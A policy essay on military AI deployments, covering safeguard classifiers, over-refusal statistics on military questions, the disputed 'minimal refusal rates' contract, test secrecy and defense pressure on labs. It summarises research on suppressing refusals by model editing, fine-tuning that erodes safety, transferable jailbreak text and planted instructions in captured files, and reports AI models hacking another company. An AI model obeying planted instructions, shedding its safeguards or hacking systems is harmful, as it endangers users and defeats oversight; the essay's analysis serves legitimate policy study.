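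OpenAI says these measures protect its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as a third "red line" against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. It also criticizes other labs for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That description fits Claude Gov's monitoring but not its training.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company can detect and stop far more than Anthropic can. But classifiers are better at recognizing dangerous content than at judging whether a use is legal. A classifier can easily recognize a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, but a request to match phone locations with purchase records looks much the same whether the people are foreign soldiers or residents of Ohio. A classifier may therefore not be able to enforce the limit on surveillance.

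Cloud-only deployment, which keeps models off edge devices, has a similar weakness. It makes some autonomous attacks harder but does not rule them out. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is often true, since an enemy can jam a drone's connection, but a model in a distant data center could still choose targets for weapons that other software controls.

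The role of OpenAI's staff is also unclear. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), a contract amendment dated February 27 provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", so the public can't tell whether the engineers may pause a use they consider unsafe. They might notice problems that an outside vendor would miss, but it is hard for them to enforce limits on a commander whose staff they are there to help.

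OpenAI may lose its discretion if it seriously disagrees with the department. The June 2026 White House memo treats that kind of vendor control as a threat, and the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's trained restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk. If an OpenAI classifier blocked an important mission, the department could make the same complaint about OpenAI.

In a deal with the Pentagon, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the deal "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The reports do not specify which settings the government can change, so the changes could be as modest as loosening a filter for one biodefense laboratory or as major as switching off every filter for all military users.

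Built In, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift "all guardrails" for government users on unclassified networks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it remained unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. The two accounts may differ partly because people use "guardrails" for both usage policies and technical filters. OpenAI knows what it supplies, but it has a commercial interest in appearing careful.

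### Why military users want fewer refusals

The clearest documented example is from 2025, when commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court's account does not describe the prompts, but an agency that fights epidemics has reason to ask how a pathogen spreads or resists treatment, and a person planning an attack might ask the same questions.

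A filter usually processes the words of a request without information about the sender's job. Anthropic reports this problem with the biology safeguards on its later Fable 5 model. Researchers developing a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease, so their requests can resemble an attacker's. The company wants to improve its classifiers and use "trusted access" programs, which give approved users more freedom.

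Anthropic's fix for the CDC similarly accounted for the agency's mission and expertise, and the court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with it. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against Anthropic. The incident is good evidence that safeguards on public models can obstruct legitimate government work. But the CDC was not using Claude Gov, so it is weak evidence about that model.

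Soldiers encounter refusals more often than civilians do, because violence is a normal subject of their work. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to be realistic and common, but also likely to trigger a refusal. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46.6%, GPT-5.2 4.2% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

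These figures exaggerate how often a model would refuse ordinary military requests, because the veterans chose sensitive subjects. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. Still, a model that answers one in 25 legitimate questions about explosives or terrorist tactics would be little help to a bomb-disposal team.

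The study also helps separate filters from trained refusals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 12.8% of the questions, which the researchers attribute to filters that a vendor could easily remove for a military customer. It explicitly refused another 33.5%. Removing the filters would therefore have fixed at most about a quarter of its failures to answer. To fix most of the rest, the vendor would have to change the model itself.

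### What a lower refusal rate can mean

A lab can lower its model's refusal rate by removing misuse filters meant for the public. The lab can't check the intentions of millions of anonymous users, so it blocks some questions even though only a few users would misuse the answers. An army knows who its users are and can punish them for abuse, so it has less need for these filters as long as it keeps outsiders away from the model.

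The lab can also remove limits on lethal or surveillance tasks, such as ranking people for an air strike. Whether to do so is mainly a decision about what the military should be allowed to do. If the law and the contract permit a task, and tests show that the model does it reliably, a trained refusal mostly obstructs permitted work. But if the model is unreliable, the refusal may be the last safeguard against a deadly mistake.

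A lower refusal rate can also come from weakening the model's general resistance to harmful instructions, which no responsible commander would want. For example, an enemy could hide an instruction in a captured file telling the model to leave a tank unit out of its summary, or a dishonest employee could ask an agent to delete the records of a search. A military model needs more resistance to such instructions than a civilian one because skilled opponents will try to exploit it.

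The overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these changes. Suppose soldiers send a model 990 legitimate requests and 10 improper ones.

| Version | Legitimate requests refused | Improper requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian model | 100 | 9 | 10.9% |
| Carefully adapted model | 5 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Model without safeguards | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |

A buyer that asks only for the lowest refusal rate will choose the model without safeguards, although the model with adapted safeguards is just as useful for legitimate work. A better contract would set a maximum refusal rate for legitimate requests and a minimum for improper ones, and the buyer would test both.

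### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document that the government had released in a public records lawsuit. The document lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

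OpenAI denied agreeing to this. A spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. But the records request covered only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same version number.

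The government changed its account several times. Its lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer while the department investigated. A department official then suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure why the government had released it. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one but gave no date.

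A department spokesperson added that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That does not rule out an earlier contract, although OpenAI's denial covers those too. The February 27 version, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out its text. As of early December 2026, the promised document did not appear to be public.

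The department very probably wanted the "minimal refusal" wording, since OpenAI says the department proposed it. It is unresolved whether OpenAI accepted it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. She may be right, but it could also describe a model that answers the veterans' questions and still refuses to follow a planted instruction. The published definition does not specify which refusals the department wanted to reduce.

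Khlaaf also argues that governments, not companies, should decide what safeguards constrain a military. OpenAI's retained control is open to this criticism even if it works as the company describes.

### Does removing one safeguard weaken the others?

Published research suggests that it can, especially when developers use crude methods. FitzGerald and colleagues edited their own company's military model to suppress its refusals. They tested many editing strengths and measured how each affected the model's answers and accuracy. Three of the results appear below.

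| Strength of editing | Veterans' questions answered | General harmful prompts refused | Change in military task scores | Change in score on a test of common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| Moderate | 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| Heavy | 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

The heavily edited model answered nearly all the veterans' questions, but it also stopped refusing most harmful prompts from a general, nonmilitary collection. The method made this likely, because it used that collection to find and suppress refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a more selective method would have the same effect.

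The loss of accuracy is itself a safety problem. The researchers examined questions that the original model answered correctly and a heavily edited one answered incorrectly, and found that the edited model's reasoning was the same length but wrong more often. The damage also varied by subject. At one setting, scores on a combat medicine test barely changed, while scores on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. A unit that checked only the medical answers could conclude that the editing had done no harm.

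Other studies help explain why the effects spread. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open models, refusals of many kinds of harmful requests depended largely on a single internal feature. Suppressing that feature removed most refusals. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent features that control refusals, so more selective changes may be possible.

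Additional training can also weaken safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training a model further on ordinary, harmless examples made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful requests. Teaching a model military vocabulary could therefore make it less likely to refuse such requests.

The context of the training examples also seems to affect how a model behaves outside the trained task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions, such as what it would do with great power. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not show this broader effect. A lab might limit side effects by training a military model on examples that make the user's legitimate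 purpose clear.

FitzGerald and colleagues recommend building military models that are never trained to refuse military questions but keep other safety behavior, such as avoiding harassment and protecting personal information. This could avoid the loss of accuracy caused by removing refusals later. But they did not test whether the other safety behavior would survive, and the evidence from fine-tuning gives reason to check.

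No published study appears to have measured these side effects in a frontier lab's military model. The labs have more data and better methods than most outside researchers, so they may be able to remove unwanted refusals with less damage. A buyer should still ask for tests of the finished model, including tests of its resistance to planted instructions and its accuracy on tasks unrelated to the refusals.

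### Do system cards cover military versions?

Published system cards mainly describe the models that labs sell to the public, and no lab appears to have published a separate card for a military version. Anthropic said in its June 2025 announcement that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not publish results for each test.

A commercial model's card is still partly useful to a military buyer. If the commercial and military versions share most of their training, the results on dangerous capabilities probably apply to both, but the refusal rates may not, because the lab has deliberately changed that behavior. A buyer can learn almost nothing about Claude Gov from tests of the commercial filters, because Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot block a request.

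A lab could publish a short supplement without revealing any missions. The supplement could list the tests the lab repeated on the military version and state whether the model still resisted attempts to misuse it. The lab could give the customer the full results, including examples too sensitive to publish.

Civilian buyers may need this information too. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the US government. A civilian agency that chose it to avoid unnecessary refusals would also get weaker real-time protection than a commercial customer. The commercial system card would not show how the model behaved without that protection.

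## What secrecy hides from outside scrutiny

Labs publish little about their military models, and the military publishes little about how it tests and uses them. Some of this secrecy protects soldiers, but the secrecy also makes it hard for people outside the government to tell whether a system meets its safety requirements.

### What an outsider can find out

A reporter who wanted to check the benefits agency's claims tool and the military command's targeting tool could normally expect to find the following.

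| | Benefits agency | Military command |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Public spending records, and the text on request, minus trade secrets | Sometimes the vendor and price, with most of the text redacted |
| Test results | The commercial model's system card, and perhaps the agency's own tests on request | Rarely anything |
| Inventory of AI uses | A public list every year | No public list |
| Incidents | Appeals, lawsuits, audits and press reports | Occasional official investigations and leaks |
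| Model changes | The vendor's public announcements | Usually nothing |

Civilian buyers can be secretive too. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it doesn't cover private companies, so a private hospital can refuse to show a reporter its contract with a lab. But an injured patient can sue and obtain records, and hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which runs a public database of such reports.

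Even basic records of defense contracts can disappear. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts had been deleted. One was a $142 million contract for Project Maven, the program behind the Maven targeting platform. A defense official justified the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

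Test records can be just as hard to get. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that does generative AI work for the government. When reporters asked for documents about the test, they received whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

The military's AI inventories are secret, but Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the military's unclassified spending covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023. GAO probably counted something different to reach its figure of 378 AI uses, and outsiders can't tell what either total includes without seeing the inventories.

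The vendor may know little about incidents. An American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

Changes to a model's training are also less visible when the model is for government use. Anthropic publishes Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave and why. It has not published the modified constitutions for its government models, according to the magazine Reason.

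### What keeps defense records closed

Officials may classify information if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. A test report might qualify because it reveals a weapon's weak points or because the testers used secret images. Anyone who wants to read a classified report needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders have trouble checking whether officials comply because they can't see the documents.

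Classification can also keep a warning from other users of the same model. Suppose Army testers discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and the Army classifies the finding. A benefits agency may use a closely related model with the same flaw. The Army could tell the lab's cleared employees, but they could not share the details with uncleared colleagues, who may maintain the civilian version.

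Much unclassified defense information still isn't public. "Controlled unclassified information" is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as technical data about military equipment. The label alone is not a legal ground for refusing a FOIA request, but it stops staff from simply posting a test report online or giving it to a university researcher.

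Vendors' trade secrets are another barrier. FOIA lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company generally doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It can be enough that the company keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. For other transaction agreements, a separate statute shields companies' proposals and confidential technical submissions from FOIA requests for five years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

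Trade secrecy can keep information from the buyer too. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. With Claude Gov, each side has only part of the evidence, since Anthropic can't see the prompts and the department knows less about the training than the company does.

Public inventories exclude national security systems even when their existence is no secret, as with Maven, so the exclusion goes further than secrecy requires. The Biden administration's 2024 framework at least required agencies to list high-impact national security uses internally each year, but the June 2026 White House memo almost certainly ended that requirement.

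### The lawsuit over the 2025 agreements

Much of what the public knows about the labs' defense contracts comes from a FOIA lawsuit. The Intercept brought it with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that the Department of Defense signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, as well as later amendments.

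The agreements turned out to involve much more than software. All four include an "information sharing" provision. The department could give the labs test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would advise the department on AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance, forecast risks, and join simulated crises known as tabletop exercises. Google also agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI.

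This exchange could improve safety, because a lab that has seen realistic military test data is more likely to notice that its model handles such data badly. But the exchange also gives the labs influence over the customer that is supposed to judge their products. The public learned of the provision only because of the lawsuit.

The government withheld most of what a safety engineer would want to see. Later versions of the contracts added items for the labs to deliver, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept did not report any test results or error rates among the documents.

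The released pages can also be misleading. None of the released Google or xAI documents has a section like OpenAI's blacked-out one on "System Oversight", but that does not necessarily mean that Google and xAI have less of a role in oversight. OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks among the documents, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. The dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" document is another reason for caution.

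### Secret rules for testing commercial models

In 2026 some of this secrecy spread to commercial models. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. In early August the White House discussed safety measures with AI companies but did not disclose them. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

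One of the measures was the voluntary framework for government testing of AI models before release. Officials went over it on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

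The framework's general outline leaked despite the secrecy. It covers closed models with national security risks and "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term it doesn't clearly define, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their hacking abilities. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, so a defense agency's secret test can determine how the government treats a model that hospitals buy.

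The framework's secrecy is harder to explain. An official told The Next Web in August that the benchmarks and threshold were classified but the framework was not. The official added that the administration wasn't "going to broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified.

Critics objected that the secrecy could undermine the framework. According to Semafor, companies that had not been briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. New competitors have to guess at a test that established labs have read about and can prepare for.

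The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is choosing, without any legislation, which companies can release products and which customers get early access. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

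In September the two sides reached an agreement on producing key documents, but the government then declined to release them, The Information reported. Its letter of October 30 listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it on three grounds: national security, a cybersecurity law, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice.
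- Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 are messages to AI labs naming "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. The government argued that it had compiled the names from the labs' confidential customer lists.

The national security exemption applies only to classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, as the rules sometimes allow, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

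The index lists the framework at seven pages, which is very short for a testing standard. The framework probably leaves most of the technical detail to the classified benchmarks or to officials' judgment. Even with this information, a hospital can't find out what a model has to do to pass.

### Who can look inside

Some official bodies can examine evidence that the public can't. The Department of Defense's inspector general can review classified programs and question staff. But the secretary of defense can cite national security to block an inquiry into matters such as war plans or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals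 unlawful but did not reinstate them.

GAO has produced some of the most useful public evidence. In October 2026, it found that four of ten military AI projects had not identified operational risks, by questioning the offices that ran them. An outsider could not have learned this from the contracts. But GAO relied partly on what those offices reported, and it can only recommend changes. It also can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which could include some of the most intrusive uses of AI.

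Congressional committees have more power, since they can issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and cut a program's budget, but they still need to know what to ask about. Toh and Ayoub write that even basic information about the department's AI systems, such as whether they are safe and effective, is often hidden from Congress. Members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing usually can't describe it to voters, which makes it harder to press for a solution. Unclassified findings are easier to use. The lawmakers who opposed cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office, for example, could quote GAO's figures in a public letter.

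Government evaluators with clearances can test the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, used to publish some of its results. In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The center was expected to keep testing models internally.

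By November, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had taken its new name and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but if the center's reports stayed unpublished, outsiders would have difficulty detecting political pressure on its evaluators.

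Courts can order the government to release documents, and judges can read classified ones in private. But judges rule only on the dispute before them. This helps explain why the order in Anthropic's California case describes the department's tests of Claude without giving a pass mark. Judges also tend to defer to officials about what would harm national security, and the government can sometimes end a case by arguing that continuing it would expose state secrets.

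### Would publishing test results help an enemy?

The main argument for secrecy is that an enemy can exploit a known weakness. Suppose tests of the drone-defense gun show that it misses one drone in 50 overall, but one in three when a drone flies low at dusk. An enemy that sends 20 drones in typical conditions can expect fewer than one to get through, but an enemy that has read the full report can fly all 20 low at dusk and expect six or seven to get through.

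This argument applies much more strongly to the conditions in which the gun fails than to its overall failure rate. An enemy that knows the gun misses 2% of drones learns little about how to attack, although a very high miss rate might encourage it to try.

Another good reason to keep test questions secret is that leaked questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well by remembering the answers. Civilian evaluators also keep some questions private for this reason, but they can still publish the kind of test they ran, the number of questions and the score.

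Secrecy protects less when a military model closely resembles a public one. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed text that bypassed the safeguards of open models, and found that the same text often worked on commercial models whose internal workings they could not see. An enemy could look for attacks that work on the public version of a model and try them on the military one. Hiding the Army's test report would not prevent this, but it could stop friendly researchers from helping to fix the weaknesses.

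A Semafor column about the White House framework notes that the government doesn't approve drugs or test cars for safety in secret, and argues that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence. But it also argues that the public shouldn't conclude that officials are hiding something important, because there is nothing to hide yet. If so, secrecy protects little, and outside experts could help officials develop better tests.

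### Ways to disclose part of the evidence

Governments that don't publish all their evidence can still let independent experts with clearances examine it. The US has done this with nuclear weapons, which are at least as sensitive as military AI. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the safety of the US arsenal. They had access to classified information and published an unclassified report, which warned that some warheads lacked modern safety features and recommended improvements.

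A similar panel could examine the tests of a targeting model and report whether they were adequate, without telling an enemy how to defeat it. The main weakness is that the government grants the clearances and can review what the panel publishes. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing the members itself, as the House committee did in 1990, and by guaranteeing them access to the raw results.

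A House bill from July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful commercial models to submit them for security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Auditors with security clearances could, in principle, check military versions too.

Delayed release suits flaws that someone can fix. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The military may need longer, because it has to install and test a new model. It could instead release the report when it retires the flawed model, if testers first confirm that the replacement doesn't have the same weakness. Officials who classify a document are already supposed to set a date or event for declassifying it. But if every later model has the weakness,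 the report could stay secret for many years. Delay also doesn't help people the system harms in the meantime.

Public summaries can appear sooner. For the gun, the Army could publish the version it tested, the number of trials, whether independent testers took part, whether the gun met its required failure rate, and the rank of the official who accepted the remaining risk. It would withhold the conditions in which the gun failed. The Department of Defense could also publish summaries of incidents, or at least a yearly count of serious AI failures. Starting in 2027, California must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents that AI developers report to it.

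Readers of a public summary depend on the office that writes it to be honest. The Pentagon's operational testing office has long published an annual report on major weapons. In early 2022 it began producing a separate controlled edition for Congress and the department, with details that it left out of the public one. Critics complained that the public edition omitted problems that earlier reports would have included. An inspector general or a panel with clearances could compare the two editions each year and report publicly whether the summary hid a failed test.

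## Whether defense demand weakens or strengthens safeguards

Comparing the labs' safeguards before and after their defense contracts would not settle whether the contracts changed them, because the labs also faced new laws, stronger competition and rapid growth in their models' capabilities over the same period. Showing that defense demand caused a change requires an estimate of what a lab would have done without military customers, and much of the evidence is only a plausible motive and suggestive timing. The question also covers usage policies, because a lab can keep its technical safeguards while dropping a limit on what customers may do.

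### A small contract and a large threat

The 2025 agreements with the US Department of Defense were worth up to $200 million per lab. The table counts the whole amount as one year of department spending, which is a generous assumption.

| Company | Approximate yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $14 billion (annualized, February 2026) | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion (annualized, end of 2025) | 1% |
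| Alphabet, Google's parent | $400 billion (2025) | 0.05% |

The fourth lab, xAI, had much less revenue, so a contract of that size could matter far more to it. The other three could lose the money without much trouble.

Exclusion is a much bigger threat than losing the contract. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of government measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", which implies at least $2 billion, ten times the full value of the contract. On those figures, a 10% chance of exclusion would cost the company at least as much, on average, as losing the contract for certain.

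Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic was asking the court for help, so it had reason to estimate high. It also assumed that the government could cut it off from every defense contractor, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The D.C. Circuit has left a narrower exclusion in force, so the threat is probably weaker now than in March. But a lab can't know how broad the next exclusion will be, and it could lose many customers before a court rules.

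The threat may also discourage people from discussing risks. In the same case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's "catastrophic misuse". A safety researcher may say nothing if they expect a public warning to lose their employer its federal business. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* also suggests that the designation may have a chilling effect across the industry. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

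### Rivals that accept the terms

A lab's refusal has less effect if the department can buy a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and eight companies had signed up for classified work by May. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was also deploying frontier models tuned for military use. A lab that expects to be replaced this quickly may conclude that it would lose money and influence by refusing, without preventing the use it objects to.

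Google had a similar experience in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir and other companies continued the work.

OpenAI's amended contract is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Days after accepting "all lawful purposes" terms, OpenAI obtained extra language on domestic surveillance. Public criticism probably helped, and the department also needed a replacement for Claude. Competition had weakened the limits on the department but had not removed them all.

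OpenAI's result still gives little reason for optimism. Rosen points out that the two sides negotiated its safeguards in a hurry and without congressional oversight. Neither company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of foreign nationals, so even Anthropic's stricter position did not protect most of the world's population from it.

### Earlier changes to company policies

Two labs loosened their policies on military work before they signed the 2025 agreements. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that it wanted clearer rules and was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones.

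In February 2025, Google dropped its commitments not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made both in the principles it published after the Maven protests. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google signed its defense agreement five months later.

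The timing suggests that both companies were preparing for defense business. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more acceptable in the technology industry, and US companies were increasingly worried about competition from China. Bowne had found by early 2023 that AI firms considered the department an attractive customer. The labs may therefore have changed their policies because they wanted the work, rather than because anyone threatened to exclude them. Defense demand would still be a cause in that case.

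These changes affected what customers were allowed to do. They aren't evidence that either company trained its public models to refuse less.

### Anthropic's refusal and its growth

Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab can resist this pressure, and the company's business kept growing. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store just after the dispute became public, and in April 2026 Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, more than twice the February figure.

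This growth shows that a lab with strong commercial sales can survive a dispute with the US military, though a start-up that earns most of its money from defense would find that much harder. It doesn't prove that refusing the department's terms cost Anthropic little revenue, because a court order blocked the government's measures on March 26, before most contractors had to stop using Claude. Demand for AI coding tools was also growing quickly, and Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had accepted the terms.

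The government's need for a product can also protect the lab that makes it. Anthropic's Mythos model was useful for finding software flaws, and officials still wanted it after the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos around April. A lab may therefore be freest to keep its limits when its model can do something its rivals' models can't.

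### What security accreditation requires

Defense customers also make labs do security work that they might otherwise postpone. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and for the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. FedRAMP is the government-wide program for approving cloud services, and its "High" level is for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. That level requires roughly 400 security controls for access, encryption, incident response and other areas. An independent assessor tests the controls, and the provider must keep scanning for flaws and fixing them.

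The Impact Levels add military requirements. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive information and unclassified national security systems. It requires stricter separation from other customers and tighter limits on who may run the service.

Anthropic also obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. To get one, a company must show that foreign owners don't control it in ways that threaten national security. Its senior managers need clearances, and it must appoint a security officer and run a program to detect insider threats. The facility clearance is the clearest evidence among these approvals that defense demand changed a lab's behavior, because a company can't get one unless the government needs it for classified work.

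FedRAMP is weaker evidence, because civilian agencies also require it and banks and hospitals have their own security demands. An authorization also covers only the systems inside a defined boundary. If a cloud provider hosts the model for the government, its service may meet the standard while nobody assesses the computers the lab used to train the model. None of these approvals shows that a model answers accurately or refuses harmful requests.

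The department doesn't always insist on strict security either. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks how well contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the department halted the program's next phase, probably in part because businesses were struggling to meet existing standards. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department was studying contractors' suggestions for reform in September.

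Some contractors may leave the defense market if security costs too much, which gives a buyer that needs them a reason to relax its rules. The buyer could instead help them pay. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed grants to help small businesses and nontraditional contractors cover certification costs, which would reduce their burden without lowering the standard.

### Protecting model weights

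A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Many of a lab's other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secret.

The military has its own reason to protect model weights, since an enemy who obtained them could take its time searching them for weaknesses. Congress has ordered a security framework for the Defense Department's AI, which Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes as covering cyber and physical security. A separate Senate bill would have the NSA write a guide to defending AI against threats such as weight theft and insiders, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

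In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, proposed five levels of security for model weights. They judged that protecting weights against the most capable states would take years and would probably require support from national security agencies. But labs also protect weights for commercial reasons and under their own safety policies. Anthropic, for example, tightened its security in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a new model would help people make biological or similar weapons.

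Supplying the military can also create another copy of a model's weights to steal. Suppose a lab keeps one copy in a commercial data center, where the yearly chance of theft is 10%, and adds another in a government cloud, where the chance is 1%. If the two risks are independent, the second copy raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 10% to 10.9%, or 1 − (0.90 × 0.99). If the lab uses what it learned from its government work to halve the commercial risk, the total falls to about 6%. The benefit to civilian customers therefore depends almost entirely on whether the lab also improves its commercial security.

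### Defense-funded research on robustness and verification

The military has paid for safety-related research for decades, and some of it has produced measurable results. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA funded a project to build vehicle software that attackers couldn't take over. Researchers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. They then gave expert attackers access to one part of the system and several weeks to break out, but the attackers could not reach the flight controls.

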